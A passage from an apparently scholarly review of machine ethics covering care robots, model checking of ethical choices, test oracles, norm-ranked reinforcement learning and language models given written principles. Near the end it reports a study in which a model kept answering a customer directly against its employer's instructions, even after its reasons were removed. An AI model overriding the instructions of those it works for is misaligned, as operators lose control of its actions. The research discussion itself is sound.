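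This conclusion seems too strong. A care robot needs some model of its users to be useful. If it can predict which words will persuade a resident to take her pill, someone could adapt it to sell her things she does not need. Leaving out the ethical rules would not remove that ability. Vanderelst and Winfield anticipate this objection and argue that robots without explicit ethics are harder to turn into weapons, because an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can target. But a small, separate set of rules is also easier to inspect and protect. In 2016 they themselves recommended a separate ethical layer, partly because people could check it independently of the rest of the system.

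They also changed their view about who should control the settings. In 2016, they listed the option of different ethical settings for different users as a benefit. In 2018, they thought it safest for users and technicians to have no access to the settings. Denying access would prevent a relative from making a robot ignore a resident's wishes, but it would also prevent the resident from telling the robot that she would rather risk a fall than be followed around. A reasonable compromise would be for the manufacturer to offer a few tested settings, all of which count harm to the resident as bad, and let her choose among them.

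Suggested defences against hackers include encrypting the rules and having the robot confirm them with a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would carry on without its ethical rules. That may be acceptable for a robot that can do little harm on its own, but an attacker could switch off the rescue behaviour by blocking the connection. A care robot that fails the check should probably stop what it is doing and call a nurse.

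## How can it be shown that a robot will keep to its principles?

Trials can show that a robot breaks its principles, but they cannot prove that it never will. Vanderelst and Winfield showed five trials of each experiment. The Andersons' care robot could in theory meet 1,024 combinations of its ten perceptions, and many more sequences of them. A fault that appears only after one unusual sequence of events could go undetected in hundreds of runs.

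Model checking, a kind of formal verification, examines every sequence of steps that a model of the program allows. The model consists of states, which record everything relevant at one moment, and transitions, which are the possible steps from one state to another. A program called a model checker follows every transition from every starting state and tests whether a stated property holds. If the property fails, the checker reports the steps that led to the failure.

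### A small example

Suppose a resident has refused her heart drug. The care robot can notify the nurse, remind the resident again or wait, and its designers rank the actions in that order. Notifying requires a working network, reminding requires the resident to be awake, and waiting is always possible. The designers want to prove that the robot never chooses a lower-ranked action when a higher-ranked one is available.

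The program tests the network once, when the resident refuses, and stores the result. A state therefore contains three facts: whether the network is working, what the robot has recorded about it, and whether the resident is awake. The network can fail or recover and the resident can fall asleep or wake up, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states to check. The checker soon finds a fault:

| Moment | Network | Robot's record | Resident | Robot's choice | Best available action |
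|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the refusal | Down | Down | Awake | Remind | Remind |
| A minute later | Working | Down | Awake | Remind | Notify |

Testers who never interrupted the network would miss this. If the programmer makes the robot test the network immediately before every choice, the record matches the network whenever the robot chooses. The property then holds in all four remaining combinations.

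The result also depends on how the property is worded. If the designers had required only that the robot never choose a worse-ranked action when it believes a better one is available, the faulty program would have passed, because it still believes that the network is down. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues, who did much of the early work on verifying ethical choices, mostly proved weaker properties like this. A checker can examine all of a program's possible beliefs, but it cannot check whether they match the world.

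### An aircraft that ranks its rules

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to an unmanned aircraft. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent makes the aircraft's high-level decisions. This program stores its information about the world as beliefs (which may be wrong), its long-term aims as desires, and the aims it is currently pursuing as intentions. Its programmer supplies plans for what to do given particular beliefs and aims.

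The researchers wrote the agent in their own language, Ethan. The agent normally follows plans that obey the Rules of the Air, which the researchers assume to be ethical. It compares plans on ethical grounds only if it has no plan for a situation or the one it tried is not working. A separate planner then supplies new plans, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. The designers have ranked these concerns in advance for each phase of the flight, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

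The agent prefers the plan whose worst possible violation is less serious. If two plans tie, it compares how many violations they risk at that rank, then moves down to the next rank. The numbers in brackets are the ranks of the concerns that each plan might violate.

| Emergency | Available plans | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Turn left into the runway lights (1, 2); turn right towards a member of staff (1, 3); go straight on towards a manned aircraft (4) | Turn left |
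| Another aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not helped | Turn left (2); make an emergency landing (2, 3, 4); return to base (4) | Turn left, then return to base if that fails |
| Fuel is low | Land in a field with power lines (1, 2, 3, 4); in a field with people (2, 5); on an empty road (2, 4) | Land on the road |

With this ordering, no number of minor violations can outweigh a serious one, so the designers do not have to decide how many broken runway lights are as bad as one injured person. But the ordering ignores probability, so a plan with a one-in-a-million risk of hitting somebody ranks below one that would certainly wreck the aircraft.

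The researchers proved properties only for the example with the approaching aircraft. In their model, it could appear or disappear at any moment, so the checker covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. The model had just 54 states, and each of the four properties took less than half a minute to check. One of them was:

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate(φ₄))

Here □ means "always", B means "the agent believes that", and φ₄ is the rule against colliding with aircraft. The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan might violate this rule, it believes every untried plan might violate it too. The other three properties are similar but cover less serious concerns.

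Together, these four properties do not quite prove that the agent picks the best plan. If turning left fails, the agent should return to base, because an emergency landing also risks hitting objects on the ground. But the properties would still hold if it chose the landing, since returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can rule out such cases. Readers who are told that a machine is "formally verified" therefore need to know exactly which properties its makers checked.

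In a later version of the work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe the result more carefully, saying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

### Checking the consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates a robot's actions in advance, so that a model checker could examine it. The checker needed a finite number of states, so they replaced the laboratory arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

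The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They did prove that a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

Dennis and colleagues also used a checker that calculates probabilities. One person never fell into the hole, and the other fell in about 72% of the time. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, because that was the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person. The calculation is exact only for the grid, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that its results are very different from those of the trials with real robots, mainly because the grid is so crude.

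They then checked the engine without a grid. The checker gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. This allows 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. In every case, if the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a person in the hole, it predicted the same for all the other actions. This result is more useful for a care home than the grid result because it does not depend on a room's layout.

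### A real robot with a checked decision program

Bremner and colleagues took a similar approach with the decision program of their Nao robot. The program is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent that uses Asimov's laws to compare tasks and records its reasons. The robot's ordinary controller generates two possible tasks. If the simulator predicts that both would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human.

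In the rescue demonstration, the rescuer had five tasks to choose from. Three would have let the "human", a second Nao, come within 1.5 metres of the danger. The other two involved intercepting the "human" at points that put the rescuer itself at risk, and it chose the point farther from the danger.

The rescuer's predicted walking times were inaccurate, so it approached from the side, but the "human" still stopped. In another demonstration, the researchers switched on the rule that favours arriving early and reduced the danger distance to one metre. The rescuer chose a later interception point and met the "human" directly on its path, but much closer to the danger.

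The researchers then proved a property for each of Asimov's laws:

- The robot never selects a task if another would leave the human in significantly less danger.
- It selects a task that carries out an order less well only if the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- It selects a task that is more dangerous for itself only if the alternative would be worse for the human's safety or for carrying out the order.

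| Number of tasks | Assumption about comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Proved in 43 to 52 seconds per property, with 1,192 states |
| 3 | None | The researchers stopped the check after a week |
| 3 | They are consistent | Proved in 64 to 76 hours per property, with 1,708,076 states |

A third task made such a difference because the checker tried every possible result for every comparison. Some combinations of results were impossible in practice, such as task A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. The program selects nothing when it meets such a circle, so the researchers at first could not prove that the robot would eventually choose a task. They could prove this once they assumed that circles never occur. That assumption is reasonable for a program that compares distances in metres, but the Andersons' driving principle would not meet it, since its preferences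 are not always transitive.

Bremner and colleagues also describe how a separate monitor could check such assumptions while a robot is working. If the robot entered a situation that the proof did not cover, the monitor could detect this and respond.

The proof does not fully cover the robot's decision program. The rescuer compared five tasks, while the proof covers at most three. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three, but the program also compares these with the controller's original tasks. The program compares tasks in pairs, so an error that appears only with five seems unlikely, but the proof does not rule it out. The checker also examined an automatic translation of the program rather than the original Python, so a translation mistake could hide a fault. The researchers recommend building a checker that works on Python directly.

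### What the proof leaves out

Bremner and colleagues believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, though only in a simple laboratory scenario. Their proof covers the robot's choice, given its beliefs about each task and the ranking its designers programmed, but not whether those beliefs are true or the ranking is right.

A program can choose correctly by its own beliefs and its ranking of principles and still leave a resident at risk of falling down an open stairwell. If the camera misidentifies her as a coat stand as she walks towards the stairs, the program registers no person to protect and the robot continues its round. It also continues if the camera detects her but a poor simulation predicts that she will turn back. If the designers ranked obedience above safety, the robot will leave her when a visitor orders it to.

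The paper on the unmanned aircraft illustrates the problem with rankings. Its text ranks damage to the agent's own aircraft 1 and a collision with a manned aircraft 4, but the code printed for the brake failure reverses these numbers. The error is probably only in the printed code, since the agent turned left as it should. But under the paper's comparison rule, an agent using the printed numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its ranking.

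*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* recommends separating the part of a robot that gathers evidence from the part that makes the ethical choice, so that engineers can check each with a suitable method. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers fully formal verification of a whole complex system unrealistic, and treats a proof as one piece of evidence about the system.

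Newer methods can express more of what matters in a decision. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) represents decisions based on risk, which the aircraft's ranking ignores. It uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between points according to exact rules. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical checks throughout an AI system's development. It also describes a logic by Priya and Rao that combines obligations with time, and work by Ghosh and Smith that allows for changing circumstances and several agents. Priya and Rao tested their logic on loan decisions and on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. With all these methods, people still have to supply accurate facts and defensible priorities.

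### Generating test scenarios

Tests of a whole robot can find faults in perception and prediction that a proof about its choices does not cover. Situations that reveal these faults are hard to find because the number of possible situations is enormous. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose having a computer search for them.

Akintunde and colleagues give the example of a driverless car with an ambulance approaching. Some scenarios should reveal clear violations, such as failing to give way when the road is otherwise empty. Others should create conflicts, for example if the car can give way only by damaging another vehicle or hitting a pedestrian. A search program can measure how close each scenario comes to such a conflict and use this to guide its search. They also want the scenarios to differ substantially and to cover every pair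 of conflicting actions. For a care robot, one such pair might be reminding a resident about her pill and keeping her medicines private from a visitor.

### Who decides what the robot should have done?

A test also needs an "oracle", a way to decide whether the result was right. Someone testing a calculator can work out the correct sum, but someone testing a robot's ethics faces the "oracle problem" because ethical conflicts often have no agreed answer.

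Akintunde and colleagues suggest building the oracle from laws, professional guidelines or examples judged by the people affected. In one version, each action has a value, and the car passes if its action is worth nearly as much as the best one available:

value of the best action − value of the chosen action ≤ ε

The tolerance, ε, is how far the value of the car's action may fall below that of the best available action. In the example, blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. If the car blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car, it falls short by −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 and should fail the test. If giving way would mean hitting a person, blocking the ambulance is the best action and the car passes. But with a tolerance of 0.5, the car would pass both tests, so somebody has to justify the tolerance as well as the values.

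They also give templates for other ethical theories. A consequentialist oracle adds up how a whole sequence of actions affects everyone involved. A virtue ethics oracle compares the car with an ideal driver. A program might learn that driver's behaviour from driving records, with accidents as examples of what to avoid.

People then review a selection of the verdicts, and a learning program adjusts the oracle where they disagree with it. The process ends when they accept its verdicts, even if the car still fails many tests. Different people may produce different oracles. A resident might fail a robot for calling the nurse too soon, while her daughter would pass it. Akintunde and colleagues do not try to resolve such disagreements, but hope the disputed cases will help people discuss them. Their paper is a proposal, so it provides no evidence yet that the method finds more faults than ordinary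 testing.

Asking people for their values may not settle what a system should do. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) raises this problem for formal verification too, since researchers have to choose which properties to prove when a dilemma has no agreed answer.

Some tests need much less agreement. Akintunde and colleagues mention metamorphic properties, which specify how a system's answers to related cases should compare. For example, a tester could change only a resident's name and check that the robot still waits equally long before calling the nurse. The tester can tell that a difference would be wrong without knowing the right waiting time.

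## Can ethical principles be built into systems that learn?

A model checker can examine a robot's ethical rules only if somebody has written them down. Many newer AI systems are neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal numbers. A trained network usually contains no rule that anyone can read. The Andersons' programs also learn, but they store what they learn as a short logical principle.

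Designers can still connect stated principles to a neural network by turning them into penalties during training, having people compare the network's possible choices, or writing the principles into a language model's instructions.

### Penalties from a ranking of norms

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 small grid worlds, mostly variations on the trolley problem, for training and testing such agents. The agent is a robot that can move in four directions, stay still, pull a lever or push whoever is next to it. It gains 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 point per step and loses 100 if it is harmed. None of these points depends on what happens to anyone else, so the robot can earn the maximum reward even if five people die.

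The ethics comes from a separate "morality chain", which is a list of norms in order of priority. Each norm has a score from 0 (fully violated) to 1 (fully respected), and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of each higher norm is

weight = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count, for example 0.01. With two norms, the weights are 1 and (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200. A small improvement on a high norm therefore outweighs everything below it.

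In the main example, a trolley is heading for five people. The robot can do nothing, pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards three people, or push one bystander into its path. One norm forbids harming someone by pushing them, and the other requires as few deaths as possible. On the second norm, doing nothing scores 0, pulling the lever 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 and pushing 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The weighted scores are:

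| Action | Deaths | Score if "do not push" ranks first | Score if "fewest deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Each chain produces the order its designer would want. But when "do not push" ranks first, the scores for letting five people die and letting three die differ by only 0.002. A high overall score can therefore hide poor results on the lower norms, and Rosen and colleagues also report each norm separately.

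They used four chains. One minimises harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. Another ranks a ban on personally harming a human above the number of humans harmed, and does the same for animals and robots. The other two add the agent's own safety to these chains, just above the number of robots harmed. The results below cover 14 combinations of chain and scenario type.

| Agent | Use of the norms in training | Lowest and highest score |
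|---|---|---|
| PPO Shaped | Subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward | 0.786 to 0.996 |
| CPO | Seeks reward while keeping violations under a limit | 0.470 to 0.906 |
| PPO-Lag | The same, but with a penalty that adjusts itself | 0.019 to 0.764 |
| PPO | None | 0.019 to 0.520 |
| Random | No training | 0.051 to 0.955 |

PPO Shaped had the best score in all 14. PPO-Lag, a method designed for safety limits, did worse than random actions in 13 of them. The random agent's score of 0.955 came from a scenario where the top norm forbids pushing a human. It probably seldom pushes anyone, so it complies with that norm by accident. High scores on such scenarios are therefore weak evidence of moral skill and must be compared with the random agent's.

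The results show that a ranking can shape what an agent learns. However, the trained agent doesn't consult the ranking when it acts, unlike the unmanned aircraft that Dennis and colleagues checked. It may have learned to avoid pushing people, or only to avoid standing on a particular square. Researchers could test which by training an agent on some arrangements of the people and levers in each grid world and scoring it on others.

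Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a dilemma in which two norms have equal force. The training program also receives a direct signal in the grid world when someone has come to harm, which it would not receive in a care home.

### Learning from human comparisons

Someone has to order the norms in MoralityGym. A designer who does not want to order them can instead show people two possible choices, ask which is better, and have a program infer a reward from their answers. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models.

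In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) apply it to a driverless car that can no longer avoid a collision by braking. Their component, the Ethical Decision Head, then takes over and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

A network called the reward model gives each choice a score, R. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring choice A to choice B is

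1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people choose A over B is 0.73, and equal scores give 0.50. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the comparisons that people made. Another network then learns to choose actions with high rewards. The score based on human comparisons makes up 70% of the reward, and fixed safety rules make up 30%.

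The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They designed the list to match a driving simulator, but nobody has yet run the system in one. The correct answers come from a rulebook. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The Kantian answer is always to stay on course.

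With human comparisons, the utilitarian version answered 17 of the 40 test scenarios correctly (42.5%). Without them, it learned directly from a reward for the right outcome and reached a peak of 90.3%. That peak can't be a score on 40 scenarios, since 36 correct would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%. It probably comes from training, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, although the gap is large.

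Mbrice and colleagues attribute the gap to the human raters' preferences. The raters favoured self-sacrifice or inaction over steering the car towards somebody, even when steering would have reduced casualties, and the network learned this preference. On this view, it learned the ethics people practise rather than utilitarian ethics.

This interpretation goes further than the evidence supports. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two raters and warn against generalising from them. The network swerved right in some of the 200 scenarios but never left. A preference for heroism or inaction would not explain this difference unless self-sacrifice usually meant swerving right. The training curves suggest a simpler explanation. The reward model's score levelled off while the true utilitarian result kept falling, a sign that the system had fitted noise in a small set of comparisons.

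The Kantian version learned to stay on course, but Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the training worked, because a program that ignored the scenario would do equally well. Their reading of Kant is also doubtful. They justify staying on course by the rule against using people as a means, but swerving into a pedestrian in the next lane does not use that pedestrian as a means of saving the people ahead. HERA's narrower Kantian test permits diverting a tram onto one person for the same reason. The rulebook would even forbid swerving into an empty lane, although this uses nobody as a means.

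An explicit program would do better on the utilitarian half of this experiment. The 40 numbers include the number of pedestrians in each direction, so a program that picked the smallest of these three counts would be right every time, except when there was a tie. Learning from people makes more sense when nobody can write the rule down.

### Giving a language model written principles

Early language models for ethics learned mainly from moral judgements. Delphi, for instance, learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, as Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) note in *Incoherent by Design?*. A designer can now write the principles in ordinary English and ask a general-purpose model to apply them without further training.

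Robot developers have tried to build in ethical principles with written "constitutions". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which gives a model a scene, some context and an instruction for a robot, and asks whether the instruction is desirable. The model answers with or without a constitution, such as Asimov's three laws, and is scored on how well its answers agree with people's. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's report on its robot models, describes training one of them on similar questions. That model performed about as well on physical safety as the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

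These benchmarks test whether a model recognises a bad instruction, which a care robot needs to do, but they score answers to questions, not a robot's movements. A model's agreement with people also doesn't show that it used the constitution, since it may have learned from its earlier training that robots shouldn't hand bleach to children.

#### Does the model follow the theory it is given?

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told 14 models to act as an ethics expert guided by a named outlook, such as utilitarianism, deontology or loyalty to family. Each model answered 27 trolley problems under each of ten outlooks and explained its answers, giving 3,780 decisions in total. The choice of outlook changed the decisions considerably. Explanations seldom conflicted with decisions under altruism, fairness and virtue ethics. The models differed most from each other under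 family loyalty, legality and self-interest.

Ding and colleagues compared the decisions with public votes and with the models' own explanations. These comparisons don't show whether a "deontological" answer was one that deontology requires. *MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to testing this by scoring a model's reasoning against criteria written for a single theory. On average, models scored highest on the two theories that programmers find easiest to formalise, with 65.9% for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for Bentham's act utilitarianism. They scored 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to. Individual models varied widely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 27.9% for virtue ethics.

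A model that understands a theory might still apply it differently to two descriptions of the same case. Nokhiz and colleagues tested three small models on four dilemmas, with three versions of each question for each of three theories. They translated the answers into logic and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers under the same theory. They report a contradiction rate of up to 78%.

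That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it represents 7 of 9 pairs, all from one deontological dilemma about lying to a mother with dementia. Two of the other deontological dilemmas produced no contradictions. The questions never named deontology, and they differed in more than wording. One stressed a duty to tell the truth and another a duty to protect a vulnerable person, so a good deontologist might answer those two differently.

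#### Does irrelevant wording change the answer?

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, provide much more data, though without a stated theory. They took 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and altered them in several ways. Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is about what one would expect from chance, because the four models disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time when asked the same question again.

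Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a first-person account is one side of a story and a neutral narrator sounds more reliable. The effect of the question's format is harder to defend. The researchers moved the instructions, asked for the explanation before the verdict, or gave no instructions, and only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across all three formats.

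The most relevant test for machines that act is by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They gave nine models the job of an agent in three simulated workplaces. One agent monitors a chemical leak and has instructions to wait for legal review. Another may recommend a dearer plan to a confused elderly customer, and the third has instructions to send a customer a link instead of answering a question about data privacy. Libert and colleagues did not decide which choice was right in these dilemmas. They measured four things:

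- stability: rewording the case does not change the choice
- monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the choice shifts in one direction or stays the same
- decisiveness: the model does not choose as if by tossing a coin
- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and the people in charge permit it, the model chooses it.

A model's decisiveness score at each level of stakes is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it takes an action. The score is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.64 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is 0 or 1. Each model went through 10,500 trials, with five wordings and five levels of stakes for each workplace.

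Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points, the largest gap for any model. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. These results are compatible with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 7.5%, which is an average over minor edits, because the 99 points are the worst case among complete rewordings.

The models were better at responding to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. But success in one workplace did not predict success in another. Llama 3.3 had a combined score of 1.00 for the chemical leak and 0.36 for the privacy question.

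Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may have a settled policy that wording partly obscures, in which case better training could reveal it. Or it may have no settled policy, and designers would have to control it from outside. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is also only indirect evidence of how models would apply an ethical theory, because it gave them an employer's instructions instead. Rewording would probably still affect the models if the instructions named an ethical theory, such as Kant's. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) cites an earlier study of one family of models in 16 languages, which found that ethical instructions do not always improve behaviour and that their effect depends on their form and the language.

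### Describing a case as a mixture of theories

A learning system can also identify the ethical theories behind a decision without making the decision itself. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes each case by three numbers, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, which add up to 1. For instance, a nurse's decision to override a patient's refusal of a drug because missing it would be dangerous might be 0.7 consequentialist, 0.1 virtue-based and 0.2 deontological. A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the case and facts such as the severity of the outcome. It then predicts which of 15 more specific theories, such as rule utilitarianism or Stoic virtue ethics, fits best.

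The system chose the labelled theory 88.89% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 85.56% without the three numbers and to 77.78% with the text alone. These accuracies are consistent with a test set of 90 cases, a fifth of the total. If so, including the three numbers added only three correct answers.

The labels are less reliable than the accuracy suggests. The 450 cases include 30 for each theory, mostly from online discussion forums. The people who posted them did not say which theory they were following, so the researchers inferred it with help from one expert. When the researchers could not find enough cases for a theory, they had the language model DeepSeek write more from a description of the theory and some examples. These cases may repeat the theory's typical vocabulary, which could make them unusually easy to classify. DeepSeek V3 also supplied the three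 numbers, which the researchers treated as true values after an expert judged that the model agreed with human annotators better than other models did.

The classifier therefore learned to reproduce labels that one group had made, partly with a machine's help. It could still be useful if, as Aijaz and colleagues suggest, it passed a case to a person when it was uncertain. It was more than 70% confident in only about 15% of cases. But uncertainty about which theory fits a case is different from uncertainty about what to do. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both want the nurse called, and when they disagree, the classifier has no procedure for resolving the conflict.

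### Learned and explicit systems compared

| | Explicit rules, such as HERA or GenEth | Network trained with norms or comparisons | Language model with written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | Only those that someone can encode | Those that resemble its training | Almost any that someone can describe |
| Consistency | The same entries always give the same answer | Can be fixed for the same input, but may fail on unfamiliar ones | Can vary with wording, format and chance |
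| Stated reason | The rule that decided the case | None, unless designers add an explanation | Text that may not reflect how the model chose |

The case for explicit rules is strongest when a system must be consistent and give the actual reasons for its verdicts. If HERA's explanation is that a lie fails the fourth condition of double effect, that condition did decide the verdict. A language model can write a more persuasive explanation about the same lie. Ding and colleagues checked whether such explanations support the verdict, but this does not show that the reasons given produced it.

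A designer can partly test an explanation by changing the fact it cites. If a care robot says it called the nurse because the refused pill was a heart drug, it should behave differently when the pill is a vitamin. Libert and colleagues' privacy scenario included such a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred to answer the customer directly. It insisted on doing so even after the legal team reported errors in its documents and the customer asked to read the policy online, which should have removed whatever reason it had for openness.

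Supporters of learned systems can reply that much of the consistency of explicit programs comes from the people who prepare the input. A programmer turns a dilemma into equations before HERA processes it, so HERA never has to handle five different wordings. Another programmer might treat being hit by the tram and dying as separate events, which would reverse HERA's verdict on pushing the man. A fair comparison would give all five wordings to several programmers and count how often HERA's answers changed. Explicit systems might still be more consistent, but probably by less than their perfect repeatability suggests.

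The better argument for language models is that they can suggest actions the user hasn't entered, whereas JEREMY considers only those the user enters. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added a compromise and a reframing of the problem to 307 two-sided dilemmas. Both people and models often preferred the compromise to either original option. Language models could also write such alternatives, and evaluators generally preferred them to those written by people, although the models' suggestions were sometimes less practical. In the case of the resident who refuses a pill, a useful alternative might be to ask whether they would take it after lunch.

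In the same study, the 15 models chose one of the new options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose one 60% and 62% of the time, respectively. The models may be responding to a style of writing that has no moral importance, but the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause.

Some designers use learning where rules work badly and rules for the rest. *Principles2Plan* (2025) presents a prototype in which a language model turns a broad principle, such as beneficence, into specific rules for a situation. A person reviews the rules, and an automated planner uses them to work out the robot's actions. For example, the model might draft "do not mention medicines in front of visitors", and a nurse could add an exception for urgent drugs. The wording of a request could still affect the draft,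 but the nurse would see the rules before the robot acted on them. She would also have to notice any rule the model had missed.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) enforces the rules while the agent is acting. The agent learns its task by trial and error, but a separate reasoning unit derives obligations from morally relevant facts and ranks them when the agent cannot fulfil them all. In the paper's example, the obligations are to avoid pushing someone off a bridge and to rescue someone from the water. Other components then keep the agent's actions within those obligations. This gives the agent a readable reason that constrains its choice, which the agents in MoralityGym lack. The method still depends on the agent recognising that someone is in the water.

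## Do several principles work better than one?

Whether designers write a machine's principles by hand or train it to follow them, they have to decide how many it needs. AI ethicists have increasingly favoured several. Harris and Dubljević (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, trace a shift from frameworks based on one theory, such as deontology or consequentialism, to a variety of pluralist ones, and they find pluralism compelling both ethically and practically. The argument for it has three premises:

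1. Every single principle gives some verdicts that people reject after careful thought.
2. A set of principles can keep what each one gets right.
3. A designer can settle conflicts within the set without making arbitrary choices.

If all three are true, a well-designed pluralist system should give better verdicts than any system with one principle. Monists, who think one principle is enough, have replies to each.

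### Does every principle fail somewhere?

Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, says that every ethical principle has counter-intuitive implications. Song and Yeung give several examples in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*. Utilitarianism permits pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram. A machine with a strict rule against harming innocent people might refuse to harm one person even to save a whole country. The maximin rule, which picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, lets remote risks determine the choice. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed it would never go outside. A care robot that used it might keep a resident indoors on a fine day because a walk in the garden could end in a fatal fall.

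These examples do not prove that every principle fails, and the failures may never arise in a narrow job. A robot that only fetches towels can probably follow "do what the resident asks" for years without trouble. The premise is more plausible for a robot that must handle whatever happens in a care home.

A monist can reply that the intuitions are wrong and the principle is right. Common opinion has been badly mistaken before, and *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) bases its system on ethical theories partly because a machine trained only on common sense could not correct such mistakes. This reply works well against a first reaction, such as disgust, but less well against a judgement that survives long reflection. A monist who dismisses all intuitions also needs some other reason to accept the preferred principle. Utilitarians, for example, often rely on the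 intuition that everyone's happiness matters equally.

Another argument for pluralism does not depend on any particular intuition. Takeshita and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of philosophers supported consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. With opinion so divided, a designer who builds in only one of these theories will probably pick the wrong one. Woodgate adds that a machine with one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reasonably reject it. *Building Moral Robots* (2020) recommends first prohibiting clearly immoral actions, then using a pluralistic method for what remains to avoid favouring one theory.

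### What can a set keep?

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, imagines a robot caring for Mr Johnson, a resident with severe cognitive impairment who is physically resisting essential treatment and endangering himself and others. A consequentialist might sedate him at once, a deontologist would worry about his autonomy, and virtue ethics would rule out harsh restraint. Yaacov's robot combines these views by giving him as little sedation as possible, guiding him gently and reassuring him.

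The gentler option sounds better than heavy sedation, but a utilitarian could also recommend it by counting fear and loss of dignity as harms. The example is therefore better evidence for considering several kinds of reason than for having several principles. It also depends on the robot being able to think of the gentler option, which is a separate ability.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers see merit in combining theories to offset each one's weaknesses. But a combination can also lose the theories' strengths, and how well it works depends largely on what the program does when its principles conflict.

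### How can a designer settle conflicts?

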